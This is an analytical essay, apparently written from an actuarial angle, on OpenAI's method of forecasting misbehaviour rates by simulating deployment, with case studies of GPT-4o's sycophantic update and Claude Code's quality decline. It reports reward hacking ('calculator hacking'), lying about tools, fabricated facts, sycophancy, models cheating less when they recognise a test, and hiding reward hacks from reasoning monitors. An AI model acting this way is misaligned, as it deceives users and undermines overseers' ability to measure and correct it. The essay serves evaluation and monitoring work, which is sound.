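Suppose a grader marks 30 of 200,000 simulated replies as hateful, which gives a forecast of 15 per 100,000. If it then marks 140 of 700,000 real replies, the actual rate is 20 per 100,000 and the A/E ratio is 133%.

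Because the conversations are real, the sample already contains coding questions, homework and medical worries in the same proportions as in recent use. There is no need to sort requests into cells to account for the mix of uses.

The simulation covers only one reply, so it misses any effect the new model's earlier answers would have had on what the user asked next. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

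### What OpenAI counted

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contributed about 200,000 each, and GPT-5.4 about 700,000 from two weeks in March. OpenAI made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, so only the GPT-5.4 forecasts properly test the method.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate or help with self-harm. Most of the others cover dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The unit of exposure is one assistant turn, meaning one reply. The graders are copies of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, and each labels only the last reply in a conversation.

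The researchers left out a lot of traffic:

- users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- temporary chats
- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI's own employees
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
- software that reaches the models through OpenAI's programming interface
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

Forecasts and outcomes come from the same filtered traffic, so comparing them is fair. But that traffic excludes temporary chats, which people may well use for their most sensitive questions, and the misbehaviour rate there could be quite different.

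### Three versions of the forecast

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other baselines. The simpler one assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model, GPT-5.2. The other uses OpenAI's older safety tests, called Challenging Prompts, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these hard prompts differ from rates in ordinary use, so the researchers had to convert them. For each category, they fitted a line between the test scores and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the older tests cover only nine of the harmful-content categories.

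If a grader marks K of N real replies and the forecast probability was p, the forecast's score is

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better. To compare two sets of forecasts, the researchers averaged the difference in score across categories. They then recalculated that average for every possible combination of reversed signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as favourable to the simulation as the real one.

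OpenAI registered its forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The researchers later found and corrected two errors.

| Version | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | Better than the older tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
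| 20 April, after release, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7, and a programming mistake had made the forecasts from the older tests worse.

In all three versions, the simulation had no significant overall advantage over assuming GPT-5.2's rates. The final p-value for the comparison with the older tests is just below 0.05, but the researchers say it should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. A reader who wants forecasts fixed before release has to use the 6 March version, in which neither comparison is significant. In its shorter account, OpenAI says only that it "pre-registered" the predictions,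 which readers could easily misread to mean that it fixed all of them before release. The paper is much more careful and includes all three versions. GE's managers made no such disclosure when they changed the valuation date in their reserve test.

### The forecasts as A/E ratios

The paper gives the forecast and actual rates for all 20 categories, so readers can calculate A/E ratios against both the simulation and GPT-5.2's rates. The table shows ten of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

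| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast | GPT-5.4 rate | A/E, forecast | A/E, GPT-5.2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 2,071% | 320% |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 354% | 511% |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 303% | 255% |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 253% | 120% |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 174% | 113% |
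| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 155% | 218% |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 104% | 318% |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 100% | 64% |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 78% | 39% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 73% | 101% |
| All 20 categories | 1,205.6 | 1,221.6 | 1,444.3 | 118% | 120% |

The totals, which count a reply twice if two graders mark it, are almost the same for both baselines, but the errors behind them are very different. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have guessed from GPT-5.2's rate. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. The median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both the simulation's forecasts and GPT-5.2's rates.

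Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts for three releases. Almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because the categories differ so much in frequency. Fabricated facts, for example, are about 70 times as common as extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's rates.

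The scoring rule also gives common behaviours much more weight. The forecast for extremism was wrong by a factor of 3.5 and the one for fabricated facts by 2.5, yet the error on fabricated facts counts about 40 times as much in the total score. Without fabricated facts, the total score would favour the simulation over GPT-5.2's rates. Counting every reply equally is reasonable for a scoring rule, but a safety team probably cares more about extremism than its frequency suggests. Actuaries face the same choice when they decide whether to count deaths or dollars.

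The paper's defence of the simulation is that it helps most when misbehaviour rates change. Its forecast was closer than GPT-5.2's rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the categories whose rates changed a lot are necessarily those for which the previous rate was a bad forecast. OpenAI could not have known before the release which categories those would be.

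### Which behaviours became more common

A developer may care less about the exact rate of a behaviour than about whether it will become more or less common. Across three releases, rates in the harmful-content categories had 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the older tests did so for seven.

Part of this gap comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the 13 changes. The older tests produced no extremist replies from any model, so they predicted no change each time, and the researchers counted those predictions as wrong. That is fair, since a test that every model passes can't warn of a change. But the simulation's correct predictions for extremism rest on rates of around one per 100,000 replies. If each simulation had about 200,000 replies, that is one or two extremist replies, and getting the direction right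 three times involved some luck. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the older tests seven. This remaining difference comes entirely from violent wrongdoing, where the older tests predicted the wrong direction twice. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right 20 times and the older tests 16.

The 92% success rate (12 of 13) in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* covers only the nine categories that the older tests also measure, although the article gives the figure just after describing all 20. Across all 20, the simulation was correct for 84% of large changes.

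The simulation predicts whether a rate will rise or fall better than it predicts the rate itself. To predict the direction, the researchers compare the simulated rates of the old and new models, so a fault that affects both cancels out. For harassment, the simulation on GPT-5.2's conversations gave GPT-5.2 itself a rate of 37.6 per 100,000, when its real rate was 56.0. The simulation was therefore already about a third too low before it was used to forecast GPT-5.4's rate.

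An actuary might multiply the old model's real rate by the simulated change. Across the nine categories with published figures, this adjustment improves four forecasts, worsens four and leaves extremism about the same. Harassment is one of the four that improve: the adjustment gives 56.0 × 36.5 ÷ 37.6, or about 54, which is much closer to the actual 63.4 than the forecast of 36.5.

### Calculator hacking

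The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing what the developer intended, so the model probably learned it in training. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1.

OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a sample of 700,000 replies, that is roughly 246 cases against 12 expected, an actual-to-expected (A/E) ratio of about 2,070% with a Poisson interval of around 1,800% to 2,300%. The forecast also has sampling error, since 1.7 per 100,000 would be only about three cases in a simulation of 200,000 replies. The upper end of a 95% interval for three cases is just under nine, or 4.4 per 100,000, and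 the actual rate was still eight times as high.

The ratio of 21 is the product of two factors. Calculator hacking became 3.2 times as common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 (35.2 ÷ 11.0), and GPT-5.2's rate was already 6.5 times the forecast for GPT-5.4 (11.0 ÷ 1.7). Anyone comparing the forecast with GPT-5.2's rate before the release would have expected the problem to shrink.

The ratio to GPT-5.2's rate, 320%, is a better guide to what users experienced than the ratio to the forecast, 2,070%. A monitoring team that saw only the second ratio would conclude that the model had become drastically worse. Calculating both would be sensible, because a large gap between them suggests a fault in the forecast.

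### Errors from the simulation and from changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people's conversations have changed since the old model's. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. If the simulation were perfect, this would reproduce the actual rate. The total error then splits into two factors:

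actual ÷ forecast = (actual ÷ simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations ÷ forecast)

The first factor is the error from the simulated environment. The second is the error from changed conversations, which resembles what insurers call mix shift. The factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Most of the error in the biggest misses came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the forecast for any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight (20.7 ÷ 2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because web search results change from day to day.

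OpenAI presents this as good news because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. I am more cautious about how far the result extends, because all four releases belong to one series and people used them in fairly similar ways. The researchers acknowledge that a model with new abilities could change the conversations far more.

### Variation within one release

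The previous model often had no single rate to use as a baseline, because its rate varied from week to week in OpenAI's figures. For the median category, the rate varied more between weeks within one release than it changed between releases. The change between releases was larger only for the categories that changed most. OpenAI sometimes updates a model's standing instructions while it is in service, which may cause part of the weekly variation.

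The choice of baseline period can therefore decide whether a new model looks better or worse than the old one. Suppose a behaviour occurs 20 times per 100,000 replies in the old model's first month and 40 times in its second, and the new model's rate is 36. The A/E ratio is 120% if the expected rate is the old model's two-month average of 30, but 90% if it is the second month's rate of 40.

OpenAI's sample of GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 sample began. The researchers chose a long window to smooth out seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts. Insurers make the same trade-off when they choose between three and five years of data. A chatbot developer chooses how many weeks of data to use, and a change in the model's instructions can make even last month's data out of date.

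### Searching for new kinds of failure

The 20 graders can detect only the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knows about, so the third step matters most for an open-ended model. Calculator hacking was the only new kind that OpenAI knows of in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. A later audit of a simulation of GPT-5.1 detected it, so OpenAI could have known about it before that release. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, using past data and a fairly common misbehaviour.

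For GPT-5.4, OpenAI predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten is 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours, which brings the total risk of missing at least one of them to 5%. The audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour.

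This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases in the sample. Nobody has tested this assumption, which is much more demanding than the rule of three's assumption that an observer would recognise an event. Even if it holds, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could have more than 2,800 cases of an undiscovered failure each day.

### Models that recognise a test

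An expected rate is of little use if the model behaves differently in the test that produced it. Williams and colleagues used three measures to check for this in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real use or an evaluation. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test, and for metagaming, their term for any reasoning about oversight. In an example from OpenAI, a model told not to run code reasoned about whether anyone would see that it had done so.

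| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "evaluation" | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The detector seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labelled nearly equal shares of simulated and real conversations as evaluations, which is good evidence that the simulation avoids these signs.

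This advantage doesn't explain why the simulation beat the older safety tests at predicting direction. Those tests also use real prompts, and the researchers did not include them in the comparison. OpenAI acknowledges in its shorter account that many of its traditional tests come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour a great deal. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. A developer who took 7% as the expected rate and then observed 34% would have an A/E ratio of about 490%, even though the model had not changed. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable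 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The error from using a recognisable test can therefore grow from one version to the next.

Developers could correct for this if they knew how large the effect was. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

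### Graders that read the model's reasoning

For the dishonesty categories, OpenAI's graders read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and some of the definitions depend on that reasoning. For example, a reply counts as "fabricated facts" only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't. A model that stopped writing down its doubts would have a rate of zero in this category, even if it made many false statements.

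Two findings from late 2026 suggest that this concern is practical. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report about a small training run that penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in that run.

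If a grader caught only the hacks that Google's model mentioned, its detection rate would drop from 88.8% to 63.6%. The measured rate of hacking would then fall by 28% even if the model hacked as often as before. Rescoring a fixed set of old replies, as Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend for clinical notes, would not reveal this, because the grader would still work as well as before on the old model's reasoning.

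### A public substitute for private conversations

ChatGPT conversations are private, so outside researchers can't replay them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat could replace them. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

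OpenAI had its recent models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the resulting misbehaviour rates with those in real use. For the three releases in the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 with recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the same rate as in real use. This is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old.

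Individual forecasts are much less reliable than the average suggests. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 is compatible with an actual rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000. The forecasts are precise enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to set a useful trigger.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either. Without the reasoning, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 in the main study, a difference that could be due to chance. The error increased most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty.

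WildChat is weakest for agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and calculator hacking. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for all dishonesty categories, so its exact size deserves little weight. WildChat is weak here because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

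OpenAI's private data present a related problem, because an agent may call hundreds of tools and an unreleased model could do real damage if those tools were live. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That share rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

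This is good evidence that the simulated tools look realistic, but weaker evidence that the forecasts for agents are right. The researchers published forecasts for coding agents based on the next model, GPT-5.5, but not the actual rates.

### Who can check the figures

OpenAI built the model, holds the conversations and supplies the grader. Using the same grader for the forecast and the outcome makes the two comparable, but it also hides some errors. If the grader misses half the hateful replies in both the forecast and the outcome, the A/E ratio can be 100% while users see twice as many hateful replies as OpenAI reports. To correct for that, people must label some of the replies independently.

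Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge the problem in a related experiment, in which an OpenAI model graded 15 models from four companies. They write that it may be "marking its own homework". They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same preferences. It is more reassuring that, for the 11 models both had assessed, the ranking closely matched one from Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic developed.

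The public registration lets anyone confirm that OpenAI did not quietly change its forecasts, but nobody outside the company can check its count of the outcomes. Unlike car crashes, calculator hacking leaves no record with the police or an insurer, so an outside check would need a random sample of the real replies and a grader that OpenAI did not build.

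## Two quality failures that users noticed first

A developer can calculate an A/E ratio only for behaviours it has decided to count. In April 2025, almost a year before its forecasts for GPT-5.4, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model far more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it should not have. OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. The company withdrew the update within days, after users posted many examples online. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its quality had declined before Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the settings and software around the model.

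### GPT-4o's favourable test results

In the last stage of training, OpenAI has a model write replies to many prompts, scores the replies with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

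The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage. But thumbs ratings were part of both the training and the A/B test, so a model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would pass. An A/E ratio for thumbs-up ratings would probably have been above 100% and seemed favorable.

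Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had called this version too sycophantic, but that it had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The warning is clearer in this account, but in both, OpenAI released the update because the user metrics were good.

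OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

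OpenAI would have needed little data to detect the change. Suppose the old version was sycophantic in 2% of replies and the new one in 6%. A grader that labelled 1,000 of the new version's replies from the A/B test would find about 60 sycophantic ones against 20 expected, an A/E ratio of 300% with an interval of roughly 230% to 390%. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had no release test for sycophancy and so no expected rate to compare the update with.

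Even with such a test, the previous version would have been a poor standard. The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had its own problems with sycophancy. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025) reports that in March Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. The senders were delighted, but their emails were early signs of trouble. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (New York Times, 2025) found that OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. After the rollback, an A/E ratio against the March version would have returned to about 100% while some of these users were still coming to harm. A fixed limit on the rate would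 have avoided that false reassurance.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

Claude Code failed in more familiar ways, such as forgetting earlier decisions or stopping before finishing a task. Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April 2026.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long for replies that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, so Anthropic expected and accepted a small decline. Users could switch back, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

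The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. The model had less and less record of its own reasons, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April.

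On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the two models for which Anthropic reports results. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

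The 3% applies only to this last change, which came after most of the complaints. Anthropic gave no figure for the damage from the reasoning bug, so the total decline could have been much larger for some users.

A drop of that size is hard to find with ordinary tests. If an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, reliably detecting a fall to 77% takes about 2,900 tasks under each version of the prompt (with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection). Running the same tasks under both versions reduces the number needed, but a test of a few hundred could still easily miss the drop.

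### Why the complaints looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different sessions at different times, so the symptoms varied between users.

In a hypothetical week of 100,000 sessions, for example, 1% would normally lead to a complaint. A bug doubles that rate, but only in the 5% of sessions that have been idle for over an hour.

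| Sessions | Number | Expected complaints | Actual complaints | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not idle for an hour | 95,000 | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| Idle for over an hour | 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 200% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 105% |

The interval for the overall ratio is about 99% to 112%, so the extra complaints could be chance. The interval for the affected cell is about 163% to 243%. It is hard to know that idle time matters, since an analyst could divide sessions in many other ways. An analyst who saw a log entry for 26 March that read "clear old reasoning after an hour idle" would have thought to check the right cell immediately.

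Anthropic had faced this problem before. Willison (2025) quotes its report of a bug that worsened responses to a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline in quality first looked like normal variation but came from three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

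### What a version log would have shown

A model's name doesn't identify a version precisely enough for an experience study. Opus 4.6 had the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) throughout March and April, but Anthropic changed its default effort, its access to earlier reasoning and its instructions. A usable log would record the weights, system prompt, settings, tools and software used in each session. Each combination with enough sessions could then be its own cell.

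The three changes in Anthropic's explanation were only part of what such a log would contain. VentureBeat (2026) lists several others:

- On 9 February Opus 4.6 began deciding for itself how much to reason at each turn, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking.
- On 6 March Anthropic changed how long Claude Code stored recent conversation for cheap reuse.
- On 26 March it made some subscribers use up their session limits faster at busy times.

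The new limits arrived on the same day as the reasoning bug, which Anthropic believes also drained users' limits. An analyst could not have determined from the date alone which of the two caused a complaint about limits.

The log also has to record what each user received, because announcements can be incomplete. Anthropic said in its explanation that it returned to high effort on 7 April. VentureBeat found that the changelog for that day listed business customers and people using Claude through its programming interface or cloud platforms, but not individual subscribers. An analyst who assumed everyone had switched might have put some medium-effort sessions in the wrong cell.

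Separate cells would still have left some causes unclear. Opus 4.7 and the instruction to write less arrived together, so until 20 April every ordinary Opus 4.7 session included the instruction. Anthropic could separate their effects only by experiment. Comparing sessions at medium and high effort is also unreliable when users choose the setting, because people with harder tasks are more likely to raise it. A developer can avoid both problems by keeping a random 5% of users on the old version for a few weeks, though those users would have to wait for any improvement.

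A log would have made it easy to trace GPT-4o's sycophancy to the update of 24 April, since everyone received it within two days. But it would not have shown how many replies were sycophantic. A log also can't easily be used to trace harm that builds up over months of conversation, because the user may talk to several versions in that time.

### Complaints as outcome data

Users found both problems without a list of behaviours to look for, which is the main strength of complaints as data. OpenAI's automated audits also look for new kinds of misbehaviour, but they search for faults that the auditing model can recognise, whereas a programmer knows what the code was supposed to do.

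*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) develops a 2025 proposal for collecting such reports systematically. People who use an AI system or are affected by it would report specific bad experiences. An administrator would combine the reports over time to look for patterns, and certain patterns would lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

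Dai and colleagues partly model their approach on the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination, which compares the frequency of reported problems with a baseline. Doctors first noticed individual cases of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccines. Later analysis of the reports showed that the extra risk was mainly in younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that analysts could have confirmed this sooner if they had divided the reports from the start by demographic group, which actuaries would call cells.

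In the proposal's ChatGPT example, OpenAI would collect transcripts and comments, then restore an earlier model if the reports revealed dangerous sycophancy on a wide scale. The proposal does not specify how many reports that would take.

#### Who does not report

Sycophancy pleases many users, including those who most need help, and pleased users have no reason to complain. Other users don't notice the fault. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) quotes a user who said that in automated work, a drop in quality may stay hidden until several tasks later. Beginners may also accept bad code that an expert would reject. Dai and colleagues add that reporting can take too much effort, that some people don't know they can report, and that different groups report at different rates.

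Public complaints have no exposure count either. Dai and colleagues describe a study of Reddit posts about ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. OpenAI could have seen this increase almost as it happened. But without usage data, nobody can tell from the posts how common such use was.

#### How publicity changes the count

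The number of complaints depends on how many faults users meet and how often they complain about them. Suppose 100,000 sessions contain 2,000 faults and 1% of those faults lead to a complaint, so the developer receives 20 complaints. The developer then halves the number of faults, but a widely shared post raises the complaint rate to 4% of faults. Complaints rise to 40, which is an A/E ratio of 200% if the expected number is still 20.

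Something like this may have happened with Claude Code. On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of 6,852 session files to the code-hosting site GitHub. She argued that Claude had begun reading less before it edited code and could no longer handle complex engineering. The analysis reached a much larger audience on 11 April, when another user shared screenshots. Press coverage followed, including *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026).

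| Dates in 2026 | Which of the three changes were active | Public events |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower effort | Anthropic starts investigating reports |
| 26 March–6 April | Lower effort, reasoning bug | Laurenzo posts her analysis, 2 April |
| 7–9 April | Reasoning bug | A viral post claims a 67% decline, 7 April |
| 10–15 April | None | Laurenzo's analysis spreads, 11 April; viral benchmark result, 12 April; Nolan's article, 14 April |
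| 16–19 April | Instruction to write less | Axios' article, 16 April |
| From 20 April | None | Anthropic publishes its explanation, 23 April |

According to Anthropic's dates, some of the most widely shared complaints appeared in a week when none of the three changes was active. An analyst who counted complaints by the day people posted them could have blamed the wrong version. Analysts should assign each complaint to the date of the session it describes, as an insurer assigns a claim to the date of the accident.

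The benchmark result of 12 April was misleading for another reason. BridgeMind, which runs a benchmark for hallucination (a model's tendency to invent facts), announced that Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reported an outside researcher's objection that the first test had six tasks and the second had 30. On the six tasks in both tests, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of the apparent decline therefore came from the change in the mix of tasks.

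The complaints deserve to be taken seriously even though some were exaggerated. InfoQ found that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely matched the causes Anthropic later confirmed. The dates match less well, since she placed the start of the decline in February, before the first of the three changes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, countered that Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users that month but had not reduced it. Adaptive thinking also began in February and could explain part of what she saw.

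Cherny's reply to another user suggests that adaptive thinking did cause some failures. The user had sent identifiers for five conversations, so Cherny could read the transcripts and check the settings. Posting as bcherny, he wrote that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the lower default as the cause. The model had invented facts on turns where it had done no reasoning, which pointed to adaptive thinking. Five conversations are not enough to estimate a failure rate.

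Linking complaints to logs also helps the developer account for publicity. If a viral post quadruples the share of people who complain in every cell, a cell that had twice the complaint rate of another will still have twice the rate. Comparing cells within the same week therefore removes much of the effect, unless the publicity concerns one version. To measure how common a fault is, the developer still needs to grade a random sample of sessions, using the complaints to decide what the grader should look for.

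### What the companies changed

OpenAI said it would treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when its A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy to its release tests and planned an optional trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement on the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give users' long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate ratings. It did not name a rate of sycophancy that would stop a release.

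OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that, in live use, the main GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users. Taking GPT-4o's rate as the expected rate, the A/E ratios are 31% and 25%. The sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 to 0.052, or 36% of its old value, so the offline test and the live measurement roughly agree. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If its live measurement relied on a similar grader, both results could miss the same kinds of flattery.

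OpenAI soon made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's user forum, quotes OpenAI's statement that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. OpenAI lacked this comparison in April, but comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow increase. Ten updates that each raised the rate of sycophancy by 5%, too little to notice in a small test, would together raise it by 63%.

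In October, OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI later included encouraging such reliance among the behaviours it forecast for GPT-5.4.

Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers and said that more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and measure the effect of individual lines. It will test changes that might make the model less capable for longer and release them gradually. Some customers remained angry that Anthropic had taken a month to publish an explanation. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dave Kennedy, who runs a cybersecurity firm, calling the delay "crummy".

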